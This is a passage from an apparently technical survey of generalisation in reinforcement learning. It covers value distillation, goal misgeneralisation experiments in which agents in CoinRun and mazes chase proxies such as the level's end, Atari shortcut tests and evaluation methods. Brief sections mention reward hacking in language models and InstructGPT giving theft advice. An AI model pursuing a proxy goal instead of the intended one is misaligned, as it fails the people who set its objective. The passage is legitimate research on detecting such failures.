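The evidence on value distillation seemed to conflict. PPG's designers, and later Wang and colleagues, reported that it improved both learning speed and generalisation. Raileanu and Fergus found that shared PPO agents generalised better when their critics had higher losses, which implies less value information in the shared encoder. Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's networks, which removed value distillation altogether, improved returns. But they also found that PPG did much better than PPO, even though it made four times as many distillation updates as shared PPO.

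Their explanation begins by dividing value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\big]$$

The first term is the information the vector gives about return once the level is known. On the assembly line, "many parts are still waiting" is this kind of information because it predicts a high return in any level. The bracket is the information specific to levels, such as "levels with triangles have long lines". Distilling the first kind should help the actor on new levels, while distilling the second ties its representation to the training levels.

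Garcin and colleagues propose that the size and diversity of the batch determine which kind of feature the actor learns. A cue that happens to match return in one small batch is less likely to match it across 32 batches from different stages of the policy's training. To test this, they repeated an experiment by Wang and colleagues that varied how much data PPG pooled while keeping the number of gradient updates the same. The actor's level information rose mainly because of the extra updates, regardless of pool size, but its value information and returns rose only when the pool was large and diverse.

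That fits the proposal, although the experiment did not separately measure the level-invariant part of the value information. It also makes it less surprising that PPG's actor kept a larger share of level information than PPO's. PPG still generalised better on average, so level information is only one factor in performance on new levels. Return on the training levels also matters, and PPG raises it a great deal. PPG can still generalise poorly, as in Climber, where its return fell from 10.2 in training to 2.8 on the test levels.

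### What the compressed actor would lose

Suppose the inspector must now sort parts into four bins by shape. All four shapes are equally common and equally likely to be defective. The ideal actor's representation has only two vectors, so a good triangle and a good square get the same one. If the encoder stays fixed and only the later layers learn the new task, the agent sorts a quarter of the parts correctly, which is no better than guessing.

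The ideal critic's representation would not help, because it encodes the remaining return. A reward-predictive representation would also fail, because in the old task a part's shape affected reward only through whether the part met its specification, so it could predict every reward from the order of good and defective parts.

The overfitted actor might do better. If it recognises level 1 partly by its triangle, its representation encodes triangles, and the later layers can learn to send triangles to the correct bin. The detail that made it fail on new levels of the inspection task would then help it learn the sorting task.

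Real actors are less compressed than the ideal one. PPO's separate actor still kept about half of the available information about which level it was in, and some of that may come from shapes and colours that sorting would need. The experiments described here can't show how much losing the other half would hurt learning on a new task, because each changed only the levels or the backgrounds. To measure that, researchers would have to retrain compressed and less compressed actors on a task like sorting and compare how quickly they learned.

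## When the agent ignores the goal because another cue matched the reward

The inspector whose actor merged good triangles with good squares ignored a detail that never affected its reward. Training can also leave an agent almost unresponsive to the source of its reward. In CoinRun, an agent trained with every coin at the right-hand end of the level will usually run past a coin placed elsewhere.

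In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues reported the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent still acts competently after its environment changes but pursues something other than the rewarded goal. Their *intended objective* is the reward function used to train the agent, and their *behavioural objective* is the one its behaviour appears to maximise. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In CoinRun, an agent that has lost its capability dies or gets stuck, while an agent with the wrong behavioural objective avoids the monsters on its way to an empty wall.

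### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The agents had no memory, and their actor and critic shared an image encoder. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. Consistently across training seeds, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

More levels of the same kind do not help, because every level the generator can produce contains the same coincidence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a pool of about 100 million training levels, a network with memory and a different actor-critic method, V-MPO, and their agents failed in the same way.

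The ambiguity dates from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun with the coin at the far right of every level.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that picked at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

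Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible instead, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have, a small sign that the coin still influenced them. The two studies used different baselines and training methods, so their results do not establish how much influence the coin had. In the two-cue calculation for PPO, the coin also kept a small weight, but the stronger cue outweighed it.

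### What the critic and the actor respond to

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher return at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the prediction most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin stood out in some images, so the maps do not rule out that it had a small effect.

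To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall.

The actor had therefore learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "being at the wall is good". The two proxies were indistinguishable in training because each successful episode ended at the coin and the agent never saw what was beyond the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that, because an actor and its critic can learn different proxies, the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

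These tests measure whether the agent uses the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence on whether a PPO agent encodes the coin at all. They first let the agent ask an expert for help whenever its action probabilities were uncertain. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

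A second policy, trained on levels with moved coins, then decided at each step whether the original agent or the expert should act. One version received the raw image, and the other received only the original agent's representation.

| Input to the second policy | Asked for help with a coin present | Asked for help with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Original agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

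The version given the raw image reacted to the coin. The version given the representation mostly asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the representation does not capture the coin. This evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked well enough that the second version would have gained little from using any weak information about the coin in the representation.

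They also say that PPO fails to capture things that are "not immediately relevant to the reward". The coin does not fit that description, because touching it produces the reward. It was only redundant during training, when another cue also matched the reward.

### A corner, a gem and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure with PPO in three other environments, all adapted from Procgen. In the first, an agent had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. It kept using location as a proxy even when training varied the position of the cheese a little.

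In the second maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, so position was no help. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to generalise by either colour or shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

The third environment, Keys and Chests, has no proxy that matches the reward perfectly. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and gets reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, an agent should collect every key because each one can open a chest. In a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, the last four keys are useless, and collecting them delays the remaining rewards.

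The trained agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason the agent learned this proxy may be that it is denser than the real goal, since the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests. Density could matter through PPO's advantage estimates. Once the critic predicts a higher return for an agent that holds a key, picking one up has a positive advantage immediately, while the reward for opening a chest may come much later. That advantage would change if there were too few chests left to use the key, but in training there were almost always enough.

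Shah and colleagues found a related failure when they changed only the episode length. Their agent moved around a 14×14 grid with apples, monsters and shields. It earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point each time it collided with a monster without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so shields were nearly always useful.

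In test episodes of 200 steps, agents trained on short episodes often destroyed every monster early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did shift somewhat towards apples, but agents trained on 200 steps collected more apples and fewer shields. The rules of the environment had not changed, but by destroying the monsters, the agents had created a situation they had rarely met in training.

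### The same training, a different cue

Low image resolution complicates the 89% result for the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) checked the images the agent received, which the program shrinks from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the red line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that often cannot see the line will choose the gem more often, whatever it has learned about colour and shape.

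They rebuilt the test with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Each training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching the same object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

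Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green.

| Object on a black background | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
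| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If it uses only the green channel, it cannot see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. If it uses only the red channel, it cannot see a green line. The agent's apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore be an arbitrary choice of channel.

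Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by measuring whether each agent preferred a green line to a red one, then using that preference to predict whether it preferred the gem to the red line. The prediction accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, which supports the channel explanation but leaves much of it unexplained. Agents trained on a red line should have had only one channel to use, yet they split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain why.

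They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and some behaved very unusually. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another performed worse than random when both objects were lines in a single colour channel.

If about one agent in 500 behaves in a certain way, a researcher who trains 20 agents has about a 4% chance of seeing it. A single case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Researchers usually train far fewer than 512 agents, so they can miss rare behaviour even when a result holds for all their seeds.

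Predictions about which cue an agent will adopt are therefore more reliable for groups of agents than for individual ones. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' choices well, but they trained each agent with a single seed. Shape had the stronger influence on their agents, the reverse of the gem result, and they attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks. Their agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. To predict the cue, a researcher may need to know the network, the exact colours, the agent's earlier training and, in rare cases, the seed.

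### What goal misgeneralisation requires

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for this failure. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent trained on a handful of levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fail in a new level before its behaviour can reveal any goal. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the new environment.

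Both conditions are necessary and easy to meet, but an agent may still learn the right goal when they hold. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a proxy when it is easier to learn than the right goal, either because it relies on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

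Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the second condition more exactly. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $R$ the true reward function, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $V$ the expected return. Training on some levels, such as a CoinRun level with the coin at the end, does not penalize a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount $C$.

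They then prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 of average return in training. This policy is therefore an acceptable result if training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. But if 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and $C = 0.5$, the same policy can fall short of the best possible average there by more than $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

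The theorem shows that a training objective permits such a policy, but not that PPO will find it, since that depends on which features the network learns most easily. Each distinguishing level, however rare such levels are, also pushes PPO's weights towards pursuing the coin.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Poor reward in a new environment is consistent with both a wrong goal and a loss of capability. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. In one, the policy is an *agent* that pursues some reward function. In the other, it is a *device* that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, without aiming at anything:

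$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each reward function or device, before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories.

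The definition was checked on paths generated by hand-written rules in a 20×20 grid. The figures are negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from a new starting point unless it meets the old path | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
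| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the lost skill in the third row, but only the test reward can distinguish the second row from the fourth. The comparison also depends on which devices the researchers consider. Here a device could see only the type of cell in front of it, while the goals in the agent explanation were specific locations. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over objectives are hard to define, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that systems of several agents do not fit the framework well. For CoinRun and the mazes, their evidence for misgeneralised goals comes from watching behaviour and from tests such as the permeable wall.

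Shah and colleagues define capability more practically. A model is *capable* of a task if tuning it to do the task well is much quicker than training from scratch. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. This makes the coin agent harder to classify. If its representation contains no trace of the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suggest, it may need a lot of training before it can seek coins. The failure would then partly be a missing capability, although the agent still runs and jumps well.

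Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that showed both failures. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it could follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that chose a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully, even though its observations included the negative rewards. A policy that gets stuck or acts at random would usually score 0 or 1 in this task, and the agent scored far worse because it was good at following.

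### Is "goal" the right word?

None of these definitions requires the network to contain a goal. Shah and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs well at the corresponding task, and that this implies no "desire" to pursue that goal. Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. Before the permeable-wall test, "move right" and "reach the wall" described the CoinRun agent equally well. Langosco and colleagues consider it enough to show that one plausible proxy exists.

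In CoinRun, "move right and jump over obstacles" can reasonably be called a habit rather than a goal. The word "goal" fits the cheese maze better, because the agent finds the upper right corner even though the route there is different in every maze. Brown and Young's results also support talking about goals, because their agents chose between objects more consistently than training required. The word is useful where it helps predict behaviour in new layouts, but misleading if it suggests that the agent knows about the coin and has decided against it.

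### Was the intended goal ever specified?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the training data did not contain enough detail to determine the intended goal. The yellow line is the clearest example. The designers could have wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training levels fit both goals equally well, so neither choice in the test is a mistake given the evidence the agent had. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Its example is an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, training does not determine whether the agent learns to predict correctness or what the human engineer would say.

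The objection is weaker in other cases. CoinRun's program does specify the goal, since it gives reward only for touching the coin, but the training levels always placed the coin at the end. In Keys and Chests, the agent received reward each time it opened a chest but none for collecting keys. Shah and colleagues note that their grid with monsters also contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since no agent earned reward for picking up a shield. The wrong goal persisted because pursuing it still scored well enough in training.

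Scoring the agent in the new environment with the same reward function distinguishes this failure from a badly specified reward. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a point for each scan of a parcel at the bay. If it learns to scan one parcel again and again, it earns a high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted, so the reward is badly specified. If it heads east to a wall where the bay used to be, it earns nothing, which is the correct score. Rewriting the reward would not have prevented this second failure, because any function that rewards deliveries gives the same rewards in the old warehouses. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies a parallel in language models, where the training reward is correct but confounded with the position of the answer.

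Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from a faulty reward when people supply the reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues do not decide between the explanations.

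## How to test whether an agent ignores a feature

The permeable wall in CoinRun showed where the agent was heading because researchers changed only one object. Changing only one feature can likewise show whether an agent uses that feature. If the warehouse robot drives the same way over yellow and grey tiles, it does not use floor colour, but it may still encode it. Researchers have four main ways to find out.

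| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the feature and watch behaviour | The agent uses the feature | How the agent uses it |
| Decode the feature from the representation | The representation encodes the feature | Whether the agent uses it |
| Map which inputs influence an output | The output responds to that part of the input | What information the network takes from it |
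| Edit the network | The agent uses the edited part | Whether other parts carry the same information |

### Changing the feature

The simplest version of the first test needs only saved observations. A researcher takes a thousand images in which the robot faces a yellow tile, recolours the tile grey, and compares the action probabilities. If they stay the same, the robot does not use floor colour in those situations. Raileanu and Fergus tested backgrounds in a similar way. Single images can't show how an agent uses movement, so researchers also change the environment while it is running.

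Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the hidden state of a game rather than its pixels. They rebuilt Amidar, where the player earns points for crossing each line segment of a grid for the first time. They then started a trained DQN agent in its usual position with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by about a factor of ten.

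The agent could not have encountered that starting position in training, since no segment is full at the start. Witty and colleagues call such states *unreachable* and distinguish them from *off-policy* states, which the agent could reach but normally doesn't. A researcher can create off-policy states by forcing a few random actions or letting a person play the opening. To create unreachable states, the researcher must change the game itself. This can also make the game harder, so Witty and colleagues trained benchmark agents on each changed version for comparison.

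### Why HackAtari makes games easier

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) used a larger version of the collection, with more than 224 variations, to test agents on games mostly simpler than the originals. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers overwrite values in a game's memory while it runs.

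Blüml and colleagues chose simpler games so that difficulty would be a poor explanation for a fall in score. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty may be to blame, and people would do worse too. If people do as well or better in the changed game and the agent does much worse, the researchers conclude that the agent relied on a shortcut, a cue that worked only in the original game.

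Their main example is Pong. The computer-controlled enemy paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and the two are called redundant features. In the *lazy enemy* variation, the enemy paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is still fully visible, so an agent that watched it would have all the information it needs.

Blüml and colleagues trained or collected agents of several types, with three seeds each, and tested them over 30 episodes per game. The value-based methods were DQN, C51 (which predicts a distribution of returns), M-DQN (which adds an entropy term to the reward), and i-DQN (which learns several successive value functions at once). The policy-gradient methods were PPO and IMPALA. They also tested PPO agents that received objects instead of a raw image, either as masks that hide the background or as lists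 of positions.

The main comparison covers 17 games. The paper lists 32 variations of them, although its text gives the number as 30 at one point. PPO's raw score was lower than on the original game in 26 variations and higher in six. The table shows seven variations, with 95% intervals in brackets. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of the results, and the human scores come from a study described below.

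| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: enemy stands still | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | −15 [−18, −10] | −12 [−17, −6] |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 [97, 99] | −1 [−2, 0] | −3 [−5, 0] | −1 [−7, 6] |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 [366, 409] | 4 [3, 6] | 8 [3, 14] | 10 [4, 19] |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 [30, 31] | 8 [0, 20] | 18 [12, 22] | 36 [32, 39] |
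| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 [12,275, 14,243] | 0 [0, 0] | 460 [200, 791] | 2,431 [1,616, 3,414] |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 [1,179, 1,668] | 1,158 [919, 1,385] | 238 [148, 338] | 287 [175, 436] |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 [6,684, 7,600] | 357 [291, 438] | 997 [518, 1,492] | 674 [305, 1,206] |

In Pong, DQN fell from 19 to −15, C51 from 5 to −13, i-DQN from 19 to −18 and M-DQN from 20 to −16, so PPO is not the only algorithm that learns the shortcut. IMPALA started lower but fell less, from 9 [7, 11] to 6 [1, 10]. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother updates may help, but they did not test this. PPO has a small standard network in the paper's main text and an IMPALA-style one in the appendix, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the network or the algorithm made the difference.

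Object-based input helped in Pong, where the score of an agent that saw only masked images of the objects fell from 18 [18, 19] to 12 [10, 15]. The same type of agent scored 80 in the recoloured Boxing game, compared with 94 in the original. Decision-tree agents that work with lists of object properties lost less than 30% on nine of 15 games. None of these agents scored in Kangaroo without its dangers, and most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

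### What the people's scores add

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online. They analysed 128 of the 160 who completed the study, across 15 games with one variation each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in the changed version of 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers suggest that tiredness or a memorised route may explain the drop.

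Only eight or nine people played each game, so many of the differences are uncertain. The intervals for Pong, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders overlap heavily, while those for Freeway and Kangaroo do not. Everyone also played the changed version last, so extra practice may have raised their scores on it. The study is good evidence that the changes did not make most games much harder for people, but weaker evidence that the changes made the games easier.

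The comparison between people and agents uses a relative measure:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

Here $M$ and $M'$ are the scores in the original and changed games, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of a random policy. A random policy scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's change is therefore (5.6 − 38.6)/38.6, or −85%, and the human change is (8.4 − 5.4)/5.4, or +55%. In absolute terms, however, the agent's final score of −15 was close to the novices' −12, because the agent lost an ability that the novices never had.

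A lower score in a simplified game doesn't always mean the agent learned a shortcut either. The Pong evidence is good because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the lazy-enemy version. With 10 million frames of training, PPO scored 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 in the lazy-enemy version, but 18.1 when it trained on the lazy-enemy version from the start. The ball therefore provides enough information to play well, and PPO can learn to use it.

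The same check gives a different result in Kangaroo. PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the version without dangers, so removing the dangers made the game easier for people but no easier for PPO to learn. Agents trained on the original game fought monkeys instead of climbing to the joey, so they had no reason to learn the climb they needed once the monkeys were gone.

In Boxing and Breakout, the agents failed because their behaviour depended on a colour that was irrelevant to the task, which is the opposite of ignoring a relevant feature. The images are also greyscale, so recolouring the ball changes its shade of grey, possibly to one close to the background's.

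Even in Pong, the fall in score shows only that the agent's play depends on the enemy paddle. A more direct test of how the agent uses that paddle would be to hold the ball still, move the enemy paddle up and down, and check whether the agent's paddle follows.

### Comparing a score with chance

In one Bowling variation, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80 [60, 96], but this was no better than chance, since a random policy scores 90 [80, 104] there. The random policy's score is called the *random floor*, and the same comparison applies to the generalisation gap.

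Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the floor on eight Procgen games. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, with two network designs and three seeds for each, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. At test time, he compared sampling each action from the agent's probabilities, as in training, with always taking the most probable action.

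| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their policy scored 5.1 times the floor on held-out levels. With the same weights and levels, always taking the most probable action scored below the floor in all six runs. A researcher who tested only the second method could conclude that the agent had learned nothing that carried over to new levels. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action gave a better score than sampling, so no single correction converts scores from one method to the other.

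An agent that always takes its most probable action can do worse than one that samples from its policy. Suppose a robot faces a shelf, and its policy gives a 40% probability to moving forward, 30% to turning left and 30% to turning right. If it samples, it turns after one or two attempts on average. If it always takes the most probable action, it pushes against the shelf until the episode ends.

Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions caused the low scores. Procgen has 15 actions, but many do the same thing in a given game. If three actions that move left have a probability of 20% each and one that moves right has 30%, the most probable single action moves right, although the policy gives moving left a total of 60%. He added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and chose from the most probable group, but the scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor. This result favours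 the other explanation, that the agent repeats a failing action, although his grouping may have merged actions that differ in some situations.

A random policy's return also affects how to interpret the gap between training and held-out returns. In Heist, when the agent sampled its actions, it earned 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out ones, a gap of 1.54. When it always took the most probable action, the gap was only 0.71, but this doesn't show better generalization because both returns were below a random policy's. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the sampled return on training levels to 6.94, but the held-out return was 3.00, still about the same as a random policy's.

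Keshari also audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects. All eleven that test on held-out levels sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, and nine do so without an explicit choice at evaluation. He does not claim that any published result is wrong. The random choice of test levels can also affect the results. In one comparison of two networks on Heist, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels.

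One independent researcher did this work with limited computing power. Most of his agents trained for about a third of Procgen's standard 25 million steps, and their average held-out score was 0.19 on the benchmark's scale, where 1 is the top. Such agents are often undecided between actions, which makes the two ways of choosing actions differ more. The two ways hardly differed in StarPilot, where the policies were least undecided. The effect may therefore not be the same size in fully trained agents, but measuring a random floor takes only minutes.

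### Decoding the feature from the representation

When changing a feature has no effect on behaviour, a decoding test can show whether the representation still encodes it. The researcher freezes the encoder, records its vectors for several thousand observations, and labels each vector with the value of the feature. They then train a probe to predict the label from the vector and test it on unseen levels. If half the tiles are yellow, 50% accuracy on floor colour is no better than guessing, while 98% means that the vectors encode the colour.

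A network with random weights also passes on much of the information in an image, so the probe's result needs a baseline. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much training preserved, strengthened or removed the feature. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a simple classifier can miss a feature that the network encodes in a complicated way.

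A probe can predict a feature that the agent's representation doesn't encode if the representation encodes a correlated feature. In ordinary Pong, a probe could predict the ball's height from a representation that encoded only the enemy paddle, because that paddle follows the ball. The researcher should therefore fit and test the probe on games where the enemy paddle stands still. The agent's own paddle should move independently of the ball in these games, because a good player keeps the two level.

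Trinh and colleagues used reward in place of labels when they trained a second policy on the CoinRun agent's representation. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a similar idea into a measurement. They split the agent into an encoder $\rho_0$ and a decision policy $\pi_0$, which chooses actions from the encoder's output. *Regret* is the best achievable value $V^*$ minus the value the agent achieves, and they divide it into two parts:

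$$R^{\text{rec}} = V^* - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0, \pi), \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0, \pi) - V(\rho_0, \pi_0)$$

*Recognition regret*, $R^{\text{rec}}$, is the lost value that no decision policy could recover using the agent's encoder. *Decision regret*, $R^{\text{dec}}$, is the value that a better decision policy could gain using the same encoder.

Their worked example has three states, and only the third gives a reward. The best policy moves up to the third state and then steps back and forth, collecting a reward of 1 on every second step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is $0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 4.263$. If the encoder reports a random state 10% of the time, the best value falls to 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, a further decision regret of 0.312.

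In a real agent, the researcher estimates $\max_\pi V(\rho_0, \pi)$ by freezing the encoder and retraining the layers after it. Hüyük and colleagues tested this method on PPO agents in a maze and in Pong. They forced the agents to take some random actions, which damages the decisions but not the encoder. Almost all the measured regret was decision regret.

Suppose the best possible return in the warehouse with slippery tiles is 10 and the old robot earns 2. If the robot earns 9 after retraining only the later layers, its encoder had kept enough information to avoid the tiles, and the recognition regret is 1. If it earns only 3, the recognition regret is 7, and the encoder has probably discarded the tiles' colour.

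Hüyük and colleagues use the split to separate two causes of poor generalisation. An *over-specific* representation contains what the agent needs along with irrelevant detail, such as the make and model of every car on the road. The later layers may then treat similar situations as unrelated, and most of the loss is decision regret. An *under-specific* representation contains only cues that happened to correlate with reward, such as background landmarks on a training course, and most of the loss is recognition regret.

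The estimate of recognition regret is too high if retraining stops short of the best decision policy, because it includes the shortfall. Low recognition regret also doesn't prove that the encoder kept a particular feature. In Lehnert and colleagues' lock, the representation had discarded the right dial, but the agent still opened the lock by turning that dial until the reward came.

### What an attribution map leaves out

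Saliency maps, like those that Song and colleagues made for Sonic, are one kind of *attribution map*. They can show which objects influence an agent's output, but not what information the network takes from each. Delfosse and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues both report that PPO agents trained on Pong used the enemy paddle to estimate the ball's height. Saliency maps for these agents correctly identify the ball and both paddles as influences, but an agent might, for example, use the ball to judge how soon it will arrive and the enemy paddle to judge how high. An observer who saw only the maps would naturally conclude that the agent watches the ball and moves to meet it.

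A feature can also appear on a map without changing the agent's actions. In the earlier two-cue example for DQN, the coin contributes 0.1 to the value of moving right and the layout contributes 0.9. A map would mark both, but the agent moves right regardless of where the coin is.

A more detailed method traces influence from a hidden layer instead of from the pixels. A group of interpretability researchers applied it to a CoinRun agent that they had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Collecting the coin gives the only reward, so the critic's output is close to the discounted probability of finishing the level. The group wrote the critic as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, and calculated

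$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

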